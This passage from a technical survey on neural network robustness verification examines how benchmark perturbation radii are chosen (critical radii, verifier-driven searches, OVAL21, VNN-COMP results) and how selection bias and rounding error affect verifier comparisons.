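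| 8 | 28.5 | 54 | 1.2 h | 7.6 h |
| 16 | 22.5 | 54 | 1.6 h | 4.3 h |

Ordinary binary search, which runs one query at a time (k = 1), should have needed at most eight queries, but it averaged 12.7 and in one case took 74, because some queries ran out of time or memory. Running more queries at once made the search faster up to k = 8, but k = 16 was slower than k = 8, probably because each query had less memory. All values of k gave the same final radii.

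With k = 2, only 61 of the 2,301 searches ended with an unanswered query between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample. The gap was much more common for other networks, as these results on test images show:

| Network | Training | Searches with unanswered queries in the gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| Same architecture | Against PGD attacks | 35.1% | 0.003 |
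| Convolutional, MNIST | Standard | 78% | 0.016 |
| Same architecture | Against PGD attacks, radius 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.053 |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | Standard | 62.9% | 0.010 |
| Same architecture | Against PGD attacks | 84.6% | 0.029 |

The spacing of the tested radii limits the smallest possible gap to 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues attribute the unanswered queries to the difficulty of radii near the transition. On the convolutional MNIST network trained against attacks, the average gap of 0.053 is more than four times the commonly used radius of 0.012. The rows don't isolate the effect of architecture, because Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for every row except the first two.

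Training against attacks usually increased the critical radii but also the computation needed for verification. By contrast, a smaller convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI, which includes a relaxation in the training objective, had an average gap of 0.006, compared with 0.012 after standard training and 0.037 after training against attacks. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training with bounds can make networks easier to verify.

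For 11 of the 12 conventionally trained networks, a statistical test didn't reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, so most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. The evidence is modest, because each test used at most about 100 images and failing to reject a distribution doesn't prove that it is correct. The pattern didn't hold for most of the networks trained against attacks.

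### One radius for many images

Many benchmarks use the same ε for every image. The instances then differ in how far that ε is from each image's critical radius. Bosman and colleagues give the share of correctly classified training images that stay robust for two of their networks:

| Network | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

At ε = 0.012, every instance on the first network is robust, and many are probably easy because their critical radii are several times larger. At ε = 0.04, about half are robust. Which of the two networks is more robust also changes between these radii, so a single radius can't establish which is more robust in general.

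With a log-normal distribution of critical radii, we can estimate how many images fall in the middle range, where solving takes longest. As an illustration, a median critical radius of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for its natural logarithm roughly match both figures for the first network. If an instance is hard when the image's critical radius is within 10% of ε, about 1% of the images would qualify at ε = 0.012, 16% at ε = 0.04 and 3% at ε = 0.1. Even with ε at the median, most instances would lie outside the hard range. About 8% of the images would have a critical radius more than twice as large as ε, and another 8% less than half as large.

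The true width of the hard range depends on the network and the verifier. The same ε could leave most images undecided on the convolutional networks with wide gaps but produce almost no difficult instances on an easier network.

Choosing one ε for each network would help, but it wouldn't make the instances equally hard. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, so a sample of images can indicate which radii will be difficult for a network overall, but not which of the remaining images will be difficult at a given radius.

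Using the same ε for an image on every network doesn't work either. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by critical radius on different networks and compared the rankings for pairs of networks. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for one pair it was only 0.13 on test images. An ε close to an image's critical radius on one network can therefore be far from it on another, so a benchmark with instances of similar difficulty needs a separate ε for each pair of network and image.

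## Choosing the radius by running a verifier

The most direct way to find a suitable ε for a network and an image is to run a verifier at several radii and keep those where verification takes the desired amount of work. Lu and Kumar used such a search in 2019 to build the data set for their learned branching rule. The main weakness of this method is that the resulting instances depend on the verifier that ran the search, which matters when they are later used to compare that verifier with others.

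### The search by Lu and Kumar

Lu and Kumar wanted to compare rules for choosing which neuron to split, so they needed instances that take many splits but still finish within a time limit. They searched for suitable perturbation radii by running BaBSR, which had been the best method on convolutional networks in earlier experiments. Their three CIFAR-10 networks, called base, wide and deep, have 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs. All three were trained to be robust at a known radius.

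1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw one wrong class at random. The property to prove is that the correct class scores higher than this class everywhere in the ball.
3. Set ε to the radius used in training.
4. Run BaBSR at this ε under a time limit.
5. If BaBSR proves the property, try a larger ε. If it finds a counterexample, try a smaller one. Continue as a binary search.
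6. Keep the radii at which BaBSR proves the property or runs out of time, and discard those at which it finds a counterexample.

The description doesn't specify which way the search moves after a timeout.

Because of step 2, each instance is easier than the full robustness question, which requires ruling out all nine wrong classes. The critical radius for one class can't be smaller than the critical radius for all nine. Step 6 removes every instance that BaBSR showed to be non-robust, so the data set is of little use for measuring how quickly a verifier finds counterexamples.

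Lu and Kumar first ran the search on 565 images, with a limit of 800 seconds, to get instances for training their branching rule. At a typical radius, about 1,300 of the base network's 3,172 neurons were unstable. For the test instances on this network, they raised the limit to 3,600 seconds and sorted the results by BaBSR's solving time into 467 easy instances (under 800 seconds), 773 medium (800 to 2,400 seconds) and 426 hard (over 2,400 seconds, including timeouts). They also generated 300 instances on the wide network and 250 on the deep one, with a limit of 7,200 seconds.

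They then compared four methods on these instances. MIPplanet is a MILP verifier that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. The learned rule is a neural network that imitates strong branching, a slow procedure that tries many splits and picks the one that improves the bound most. The online version also adjusts this network during verification. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of branches and the share of timeouts.

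| Set | BaBSR | MIPplanet | Learned rule | Learned rule, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 545 s; 579; 0% | 1,499 s; –; 16.5% | 273 s; 286; 0.2% | 209 s; 253; 0.2% |
| Base, medium | 1,370 s; 1,405; 0% | 2,241 s; –; 43.0% | 592 s; 583; 0.4% | 556 s; 502; 0.1% |
| Base, hard | 3,128 s; 2,494; 41.3% | 2,251 s; –; 46.2% | 1,577 s; 995; 21.6% | 1,369 s; 814; 18.3% |
| Wide | 4,137 s; 843; 0% | 5,855 s; –; 74.3% | 2,368 s; 387; 12.7% | 2,179 s; 354; 9.5% |
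| Deep | 4,016 s; 417; 0% | 5,426 s; –; 60.8% | 2,309 s; 209; 4.8% | 2,220 s; 199; 4.0% |

The branch counts cover only instances that every method solved. MIPplanet has none because Gurobi counts branches differently.

### Why BaBSR never times out on the easier sets

The easy and medium sets contain only instances that BaBSR solved within the time limit, so its timeout rate on them is zero by construction. MIPplanet's timeout rates of 16.5% and 43.0% measure how often it fails on instances that BaBSR solves. Measuring how often BaBSR fails on instances that MIPplanet solves would require a set selected using MIPplanet.

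A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that verifiers A and B are equally good. On any instance, each takes 400, 1,600 or 3,000 seconds or times out at 3,600, with equal probability and independently of the other. If we grade the instances by A's time, as in the data set, we get:

| Set | A: average time | A: timeouts | B: average time | B: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 s | 0% | 2,150 s | 25% |
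| Medium | 1,600 s | 0% | 2,150 s | 25% |
| Hard | 3,300 s | 50% | 2,150 s | 25% |

Verifier A looks far better on the easy set and far worse on the hard one, although the two verifiers have the same abilities. Real solving times are correlated, because a small margin or loose bounds slow down most verifiers. MIPplanet's timeout rate rises from the easy to the medium set, so BaBSR's grades partly predict difficulty for MIPplanet. But from the medium to the hard set, MIPplanet's average time rises by only 10 seconds while BaBSR's more than doubles, so much of the difference between those two sets is specific to BaBSR.

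On the hard set, BaBSR timed out on 41.3% of instances (176 of 426) and MIPplanet on 46.2%. This comparison is less one-sided because BaBSR could fail too, but the search still influences it. BaBSR's timeout rate depends on how many timed-out radii the search kept and on where the hard set begins. If the set had started at 3,000 seconds instead of 2,400, it would have contained fewer instances that BaBSR solved, and BaBSR's timeout rate would have been higher.

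The grading also limits BaBSR's average time, which can't be more than 800 seconds on the easy set or less than 2,400 on the hard one. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, MIPplanet averaged about 1,090 seconds on the hard instances it solved, and BaBSR about 2,800, so MIPplanet's average is lower even though it solved fewer instances.

Lu and Kumar acknowledge that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium sets are not comparable with those of the other methods, but state that all the other numbers should be fair. However, the search also used BaBSR for the wide and deep sets, and BaBSR has no timeouts there either. On the wide network, the learned rule timed out on 12.7% of the instances but took 43% less time than BaBSR on average, so ranking the two methods by timeouts alone would put the slower one first.

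A smaller test in the same paper is even more one-sided. To compare BaBSR with the verifier Neurify, Lu and Kumar took the 200 MNIST instances that BaBSR had solved fastest, all within a minute, and gave Neurify two minutes for each. Neurify timed out on 183. So many failures suggest a real weakness on this network, but BaBSR could not have failed on instances chosen this way. Neurify also came first in the later comparison by Xu and colleagues, though that comparison didn't include BaBSR.

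### Comparisons that survive the selection

The comparison between BaBSR and the learned rule is the most reliable. Both compute bounds in the same way and differ only in which neuron they split, so any difference in time comes from the branching. The selection favoured BaBSR on the easy and medium sets, and the learned rule still took about half the time or less. On the hard set, the selection was biased against BaBSR, so the improvement there may be somewhat exaggerated. Over all 1,666 instances on the base network, BaBSR timed out on 10.6% and the learned rule on 5.8%.

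The learned rule relies partly on BaBSR. When one of its splits improves the bound too little, the program also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better of the two. On the base network, BaBSR supplied 6.6% of the splits on average, but 65.3% on one instance.

A comparison of two verifiers is also fairer if neither took part in the search. Lu and Kumar ran MIPplanet and another MILP verifier on 100 random instances from the base network. MIPplanet averaged 1,732 seconds, compared with 2,737 for the other verifier, and was faster on 78 instances. Because BaBSR chose the radii, neither had the advantage of guaranteed success. The result still applies only to the kind of instance that BaBSR selects.

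The verifier used to choose the radius doesn't always perform best. Lu and Kumar repeated the experiment on three MNIST networks, with 100 instances each, again chosen with BaBSR. On the smallest network, with 1,226 ReLUs, MIPplanet solved every instance and took 411 seconds on average, compared with 878 for BaBSR. On the wide and deep networks, with 4,804 and 5,196 ReLUs, MIPplanet timed out on 99.0% and 83.3% of the instances, while BaBSR again had no timeouts. This suggests that MIPplanet's performance depends heavily on network size, though the exact timeout rates also depend on how the instances were chosen.

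Another solution is to let every verifier run its own search. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) compares five MILP methods on networks whose neurons output one of two values. The radius ε limits the total change over all pixels. Each six-step search starts at ε = 1, doubles ε after each proof until the first failure, and then halves the remaining interval. Different methods can therefore test different radii. A method's score is the largest radius it proved safe, averaged over ten images.

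All five methods scored 7.23 on the smallest of nine networks, while their scores on the largest ranged from 0.64 to 3.88. No method was tested on instances selected by running another, so these scores avoid the bias in the BaBSR sets. However, they measure only the ability to prove robustness. A method gets no credit for finding a counterexample, and the search treats a timeout the same as a counterexample.

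### Accepting a radius by the size of the search tree

A verifier's work can also be measured by the size of its branch-and-bound search tree instead of its running time. Each node is one piece of the problem, so a tree with a single node means that the verifier finished without splitting the problem. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, used tree size to choose radii for testing their verifier, Oliva. They searched for these radii with a plain branch-and-bound verifier based on the triangle relaxation.

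1. Start with the range from 0 to 16/255 and run the plain verifier at the midpoint, 8/255.
2. If the tree has more than one node, accept this ε and go to the next image.
3. If the verifier proved robustness at the first node, continue in the upper half of the range. If it found a counterexample there, continue in the lower half.
4. Stop when a fixed budget runs out.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of relaxations shows what this rule selects. Suppose that the range runs from 0 to 0.32.

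| ε | Triangle bound | Result at the first node | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | below 0 | The point with the lowest relaxed margin is a real counterexample | Try a smaller ε |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | Proved robust | Try a larger ε |
| 0.12 | −0.01 | No proof, and the lowest point is not a counterexample | Accept |

In this network, the rule accepts radii between about 0.117, where the triangle relaxation first fails, and the critical radius of 0.15, where the first node starts to yield a real counterexample. The lower end depends on the verifier's relaxation, so another verifier may solve an accepted instance without splitting.

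The rule can also accept easy instances. At ε = 0.12, a single split on the second neuron finishes the proof, so the accepted instance has a tree of only three nodes. Most trees in the real data set were much larger, and more than half had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Zhang and colleagues collected 690 instances on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. These cover only 268 pairs of network and image, so many images appear with several radii, although the search as described accepts one radius per image.

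The rule removes trivial instances but not hopeless ones, because it has no upper limit on the size of the tree. With 1,000 seconds per instance, the verifiers solved the following numbers:

| Network | Instances | Plain verifier | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 |
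| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 |
| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 |

The plain verifier, which ran the search, solved only 40% of the instances. The selection guaranteed that its first bound would fail on every instance, but did not guarantee this for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. The plain verifier also had no guaranteed successes, unlike BaBSR on the sets that BaBSR had selected.

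Oliva uses the same relaxation and splitting rule as the plain verifier but first examines the pieces that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which makes this the most informative comparison in the table. Oliva was much faster on non-robust instances. The two were about equal on robust instances, because a proof has to cover every piece regardless of order. Oliva's advantage therefore depends on keeping radii that have counterexamples. Lu and Kumar's filter discards a radius whenever BaBSR finds a counterexample, so a set built that way would probably have shown a much smaller advantage for Oliva.

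*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) later reported a different ranking on networks of the same designs. With 1,000 seconds again allowed for each of 500 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 371 and Oliva 328. α,β-CROWN produced more proofs (364 to 284), while Oliva found more counterexamples (44 to 7). The cause of the reversal is unclear, because the paper doesn't explain how the radii were chosen and the experiments ran on a machine with twice as much memory. One plausible explanation is a different mix of robust and non-robust instances.

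*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) had already used tree size to select 552 instances that it describes as neither too easy nor too hard. It shows the distribution of tree sizes but gives no explicit search procedure or cut-offs. The plain verifier solved 230 of the instances (42%), so this selection also included many that it couldn't finish.

### Time and tree size as targets

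A benchmark's time limit applies to solving time, which any verifier can report. But solving time depends on the machine and on what else is running. Lu and Kumar verified 16 instances at once, one per processor core. On a 20-core machine, MIPplanet solved the same instances much faster when only about four ran in parallel. BaBSR's times varied similarly, because it also uses Gurobi. A radius that takes BaBSR 2,300 seconds on a lightly loaded machine could count as hard on a busy one.

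A tree-size target avoids this problem as long as the verifier makes the same splits on every machine. It also separates the number of steps in the search from the time each step takes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Lu and Kumar, one linear program took about 1.1 seconds on the base network, 4.9 on the wide one and 9.6 on the deep one. BaBSR's average times on the wide and deep sets were almost equal, but its average tree had half as many branches on the deep network as on the wide one. A benchmark for branching rules might need trees of similar size on both networks, while one for whole verifiers should probably use problems that take similar times.

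However, tree size is hard to compare between verifiers. On the wide network, MIPplanet's branch count on timed-out instances ranged from 1 to 7,479. Lu and Kumar suspect that Gurobi often spends a long time adding constraints to tighten the problem before it branches. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the instance with one branch would look trivial, although the solver couldn't finish it in two hours.

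### The cost of searching

Neither Lu and Kumar nor Zhang and colleagues report how many verifier runs an average search took. Six runs of a binary search narrow the starting range to 1/64 of its width, so a search from 0 to 16/255 ends with an interval 0.25/255 wide. Six BaBSR runs can take up to six hours of processor time per image with the 3,600-second limit, or twelve hours with the 7,200-second limit.

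The published averages also give a lower bound on the search's total compute time. Running BaBSR once on each of the 2,216 test instances takes about 1,360 hours on one core, or 85 hours on 16 cores. The search took longer because it also tested radii that it then discarded.

Searching by tree size can be much faster. The verifier processes only the first node at each rejected radius, and at an accepted radius it can stop as soon as it has to split. If each first node takes about as long as one of BaBSR's linear programs on the deep network, six runs take roughly a minute. The search takes longer if it also has to check that the tree stays below some maximum size, because the verifier must then continue until it finishes or exceeds that size.

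Searching separately for each verifier multiplies the computing time. The integer-programming comparison has nine networks, ten images and five methods, so a search of six runs for each combination comes to 2,700 runs, each with a limit of an hour. Tracing the whole transition for each image takes even more runs. In their warm-starting study, Bosman and colleagues tested an average of at least 26 radii for each pair of network and image, and the timeouts alone took 474 hours.

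Reusing work from one radius to the next can make the search faster. Bosman and colleagues found that starting from the search tree of the smaller radius cut the average time at the larger one from 538 to 16 seconds, for pairs of radii that their general-purpose solver had proved robust on one of the networks. They haven't yet tested the technique in a leading verifier. The OVAL21 benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) uses an attack and a quickly computed bound during the search instead of complete verification.

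## Choosing the radius from an attack and a cheap bound

The OVAL verifier team proposed the OVAL21 benchmark for the 2021 competition because most robustness benchmarks used the same radius for every image. Some of the resulting instances were easy for every tool, and others too hard for any tool to solve within the usual time limits. OVAL21 instead gives each pair of network and image its own radius.

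The benchmark uses three CIFAR-10 networks with the same base, wide and deep designs as in Lu and Kumar's data set, all trained to be robust at ε = 2/255. The team drew ten correctly classified test images at random for each network, which gives 30 instances, and set a limit of 720 seconds per instance. The correct class has to beat all nine others, whereas Lu and Kumar had picked a single wrong class. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* describes the search for each image:

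1. Run a binary search between 0 and 16/255 for the largest ε at which an attack finds no counterexample. The attack is MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD whose steps also take earlier gradients into account.
2. Run another binary search for the smallest ε at which a lower bound on the margin fails to prove robustness.
3. Call the smaller of the two results ε_lb and the larger ε_ub, and set ε = ⅓ε_lb + ⅔ε_ub.

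The bound in step 2 comes from the triangle relaxation, which needs limits on every neuron's input. Computing tight limits for thousands of neurons can take longer than bounding the margin itself. The search therefore computes these limits with fast methods. It keeps them fixed while it optimises the bound on the margin, and it never splits a neuron.

The competition report gives the tolerance of both searches as 0.1, without a unit. This tolerance can't be on the same scale as ε, because the range from 0 to 16/255 is only 0.063 wide. If the unit is 1/255, each search takes eight steps, so choosing a radius takes eight attacks and eight bound computations. In Lu and Kumar's search, by contrast, a single BaBSR run could take an hour or more.

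### What the two searches guarantee

The critical radius lies between ε_lb and ε_ub, up to the tolerance. It is at least ε_lb because the bound proves that no counterexample exists at that radius. The attack found a counterexample just above ε_ub, so the critical radius is no larger than that. The upper limit is missing only if the attack fails all the way to 16/255.

At radii between ε_lb and ε_ub, neither the attack nor the bound settles the instance, so a verifier that used only these two methods would return "unknown". The formula places ε twice as close to ε_ub as to ε_lb, and the competition report gives no reason for these weights.

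The procedure removes instances that are easy for these two methods, but it doesn't measure how much work remains. A complete verifier might finish the proof after a few splits, or it might need days.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of relaxations shows both how the rule works and how it can go wrong. Its critical radius is 0.15, and a perfect attack succeeds from there on. Interval bounds stop proving robustness at 0.075, so with these bounds the rule gives

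ε = ⅓ × 0.075 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.125.

The instance is robust at this radius, with a minimum margin of 0.05. The triangle bound is −0.025, so even this tighter relaxation can't prove robustness without a split. Splitting on the second neuron gives lower bounds of 0.05 and 0.15 in the two cases, which completes the proof.

The table adds the triangle relaxation, which fails from about 0.117, and a weaker attack that finds no counterexample below 0.18.

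| Bound used in the search | Attack succeeds from | Chosen ε | Minimum margin | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.05 | Robust |
| Triangle | 0.15 | 0.139 | 0.02 | Robust |
| Interval | 0.18 | 0.145 | 0.01 | Robust |
| Triangle | 0.18 | 0.159 | −0.02 | Non-robust |

With a perfect attack, replacing the interval bound with the triangle bound narrows the window from 0.075 to 0.033 and moves ε from 83% to 93% of the critical radius. The instance is still robust, but the verifier has less margin.

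With the weaker attack, the choice of bound even changes the correct answer. Write b for the radius at which the bound starts to fail, a for the radius at which the attack starts to succeed, and ε* for the critical radius. The chosen ε is below ε* exactly when

a − ε* < ½(ε* − b).

The attack may overshoot the critical radius by up to half the bound's shortfall. In this network, the allowed overshoot is 0.0375 with interval bounds but only 0.017 with the triangle relaxation. Improving the bound without improving the attack therefore makes non-robust instances more likely.

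In the 2021 competition, several verifiers found counterexamples for two of the benchmark's 30 instances, at radii where the search's own attack had presumably failed. Each of these answers earned the full ten points, which the rules reserved for counterexamples that random tests and simple attacks had missed. Such instances are useful for testing how well a verifier finds counterexamples that are hard to find.

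A rule that uses only an attack is more prone to this error. The two SRI ResNet benchmarks in the 2022 competition set ε to 0.7 times the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, up to a maximum. Verifiers still found counterexamples for 12 of the 72 instances in one benchmark and 11 of 72 in the other. In those cases, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was at least 43% larger than the critical radius.

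### How well OVAL21 separated the verifiers

The 2021 competition also included benchmarks with fixed radii, so the same tool versions can be compared on both kinds of benchmark. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved.

| Verifier | OVAL21 | Marabou-cifar10 | Cifar2020 | Cifar10_resnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 53 | 190 | 58 |
| OVAL | 14 | 53 | 187 | – |
| VeriNet | 13 | 52 | 181 | 48 |
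| ERAN | 8 | 52 | 150 | 43 |
| Marabou | 6 | 29 | – | 39 |
| nnenum | 3 | – | 75 | – |

A dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark. NNV reported 16 robust instances on OVAL21, but penalties for answers that conflicted with other tools' answers gave it a negative score, so the table omits it.

The four leading tools performed almost equally on Marabou-cifar10, which uses radii of 0.012 and 0.024. Nearly all the instances they solved were non-robust, and a good attack was enough to solve those. The tuned radii in OVAL21 widened the gap between strong and weak tools. ERAN solved 57% as many instances as the leaders on OVAL21, compared with 79% on Cifar2020, and nnenum solved 21% as many, compared with 39%.

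They did not separate the top three tools, which solved 13 or 14 instances each. Speed decided their order, and OVAL scored highest because it was the fastest tool on 11 instances. With only 30 instances, a difference of one solved instance means little.

The OVAL team designed the benchmark, but the radius search gave the OVAL verifier no obvious advantage. Like the search, the verifier uses MI-FGSM to look for counterexamples, and one of its two main bounding methods solves essentially the same relaxation. Its first steps were therefore likely to fail on these instances.

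### How the benchmark aged

The search set each window using the attack and bound available in 2021, and verifiers have improved since then. The next table shows how many OVAL21 instances verifiers solved in two rounds of the competition and in the 2026 experiments by Troxell and colleagues.

| Verifier | 2021 (720 s) | 2022 (720 s) | 2026 rerun (360 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 26 | 15 |
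| OVAL | 14 | – | – |
| VeriNet | 13 | 18 | – |
| MN-BaB | – | 20 | – |
| ERAN | 8 | – | – |
| Marabou | 6 | 19 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 18 |
| PyRAT | – | – | 8 |
| nnenum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Within a year, the best result rose from 14 to 26 of 30 instances, which left only four on which the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, could improve. In 2022, it solved at least six of the first eight instances in under 13 seconds each, a small fraction of the time limit, so these were no longer hard for it.

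Better algorithms may not fully explain the rise. The 2022 competition offered a wider choice of machines, and the two rounds probably used different images. Both α,β-CROWN and VeriNet found two counterexamples in 2021 but only one in 2022, which would be odd if the instances had stayed the same. Still, nnenum solved three instances in one round and four in the other, so a general drop in difficulty is unlikely to explain why α,β-CROWN gained 12.

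The 2026 rerun halved the time limit and used no GPU, so its results don't continue this trend. These changes probably explain much of the fall in α,β-CROWN's total. Marabou, which runs on CPUs, averaged 111 seconds, compared with 161 for NeuralSAT and 237 for α,β-CROWN. The five tools' results on the benchmark still differed widely, but their order reflects the hardware as well as the methods.

An instance that the original search accepted as unsettled may need no split at all in a verifier that computes tighter bounds. The search kept the limits on each neuron's input fixed, while α,β-CROWN can optimise them together with the bound on the margin. Its developers noted in 2021 that this can give a better bound than solving the usual triangle relaxation exactly.

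Rerunning the search with current methods would update the benchmark. A better attack would lower ε_ub and a better bound would raise ε_lb, moving both closer to the critical radius. The chosen ε could rise or fall. Because of the weights, lowering ε_ub shifts ε twice as far as raising ε_lb by the same amount. The new instances would be hard to compare with the old ones, which is a reason to keep the original radii in a benchmark meant to track progress over several years.

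### What tuned radii leave out

A benchmark tuned to be hard can't show how often a verifier would succeed in ordinary use. A user may need a proof at one particular radius, such as the largest sensor error a system must tolerate. At that radius, some inputs will be easy, some hard and some hopeless. α,β-CROWN solved 47% of OVAL21 instances in 2021, but that figure doesn't estimate its success rate on such a mixture. Leaving out the easy instances also hides differences in start-up time, and leaving out the hopeless ones removes problems that later tools might solve.

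De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, defend the omission. They used 300 instances from Lu and Kumar's set, the forerunner of OVAL21, and considered the set an effective test because it lacks instances that are easy for every method or hard for every method. They also added a set with fixed radii, on two larger networks trained with COLT, a method that combines attacks with provable bounds. For each network, they set ε to the training radius, took the first 100 test images, and removed the misclassified ones. This left 82 instances at ε = 2/255 and 56 at ε = 8/255.

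The table shows the share of instances that timed out after an hour. De Palma and colleagues introduced the verifier BaDNB. One version of BaBSR computes bounds with Gurobi, and the other uses a specialised method that runs on a GPU.

| Verifier | Tuned, base | Tuned, wide | Tuned, deep | Fixed, 2/255 | Fixed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 7% | 4% | 0% | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| BaBSR, GPU bounds | 20% | 10% | 3% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
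| BaBSR, Gurobi | 25% | 17% | 7% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| MILP verifier | 57% | 38% | 25% | 25.6% | 37.5% |

BaDNB had the fewest timeouts in every column, so its advantage over the other three doesn't depend on tuned radii. With tuned radii, the MILP verifier timed out more than twice as often as the Gurobi version of BaBSR, but with fixed radii the two were almost equal. Part of this difference may come from the search, since Lu and Kumar had used BaBSR to choose the tuned radii. The networks in the fixed set are also larger, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, compared with at most 6,756 in the tuned set. We can't separate these two explanations using the table.

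The fixed set also shows a drawback of such a benchmark. At ε = 2/255, even the MILP verifier solved 61 of the 82 instances within an hour, so fewer than a quarter of the instances account for its gap to BaDNB. The rest can show only differences in speed.

Cifar10_resnet, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed for the 2021 competition, combines the two approaches, using an attack and a fast bound to choose one radius per network instead of one per image. On the larger of its two networks, 61.41% of test images withstood a PGD attack at ε = 2/255, but CROWN, a fast method that computes a single bound, could prove only 0.24% robust. At ε = 1/255, the shares were 69.75% and 23.28%. The team chose 1/255 for this network and 2/255 for the smaller one, where the shares were 54.82% and 26.88%.

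They then removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample but kept those that CROWN could verify. About half of the remaining images on the smaller network and a third on the larger one should therefore have been easy for any tool with bounds at least as good as CROWN's. The benchmark still separated the leading tools, as α,β-CROWN solved 58 of the 72 instances and VeriNet solved 48. For a set of larger networks in the following year's competition, the same team also removed the images that CROWN could verify.

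## Known answers and rounding error near the critical radius

As ε approaches the critical radius, an instance becomes harder to solve and its correct answer harder to establish. Attacks also become less reliable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares PGD with a MILP verifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images, using a network trained for ε = 0.4. The verifier settled every image at that radius. It found counterexamples for 2,285 correctly classified images, and PGD found none for 976 of those images (43%). Across the networks tested, PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest counterexample was almost ε from the image.

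If the complete verifiers time out as well, a false proof can go unnoticed. In the 2026 competition, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, proved 123. ACT may be right, but Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers removed every instance for which they found a counterexample. Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark in 2023, but according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), those proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

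### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³, so the result is 0. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

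A neural network adds up thousands of products, and different libraries and processors may add them in different orders. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines. Single precision, a common format on GPUs, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 10, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 10⁻⁶ apart, and the rounding errors from many operations can add up to more than that.

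These differences are harmless when the minimum margin is 0.1. But the minimum margin is zero at the critical radius, so a rounding error near that radius can change the margin's sign. Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. If it raises a lower bound from just below zero to just above, the verifier reports a false proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such errors can be exploited systematically. They searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

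### Computing the exact radius

Troxell and colleagues obtain known answers for small networks by computing the critical radius with a MILP. An ordinary robustness query fixes the radius, but this program treats it as an unknown t and makes it as small as possible. For each wrong class k, it minimises t subject to

−t ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate i,

f_k(x) ≥ f_y(x),

and the equations that connect x to the scores. Only the ReLUs are not linear. The program gives each unstable neuron a switch s, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output a must satisfy

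a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s is 0, the constraint a ≤ u·s forces the output to 0, and a ≥ z then means the input is at most 0. When s is 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, so the output equals the input, which can't be negative. This is called a big-M encoding because the constants u and −l are large enough that whichever upper limit doesn't apply has no effect. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints would describe the triangle relaxation.

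For each wrong class k, let t_k be the smallest radius at which k can match or beat the correct class. The critical radius is the smallest t_k.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of relaxations has four settings of its switches. The nearest counterexample is 0.15 away when both neurons are active, and also when only the second is active. The other two settings allow no counterexample, so the program returns 0.15, the known critical radius.

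Troxell and colleagues applied the method to networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each. They set ε to a fraction of the exact radius, from 0.5 to above 0.999, which gave 31 robust instances.

| Verifier | Solved (of 31) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s |
| nnenum | 24 | 136 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s |

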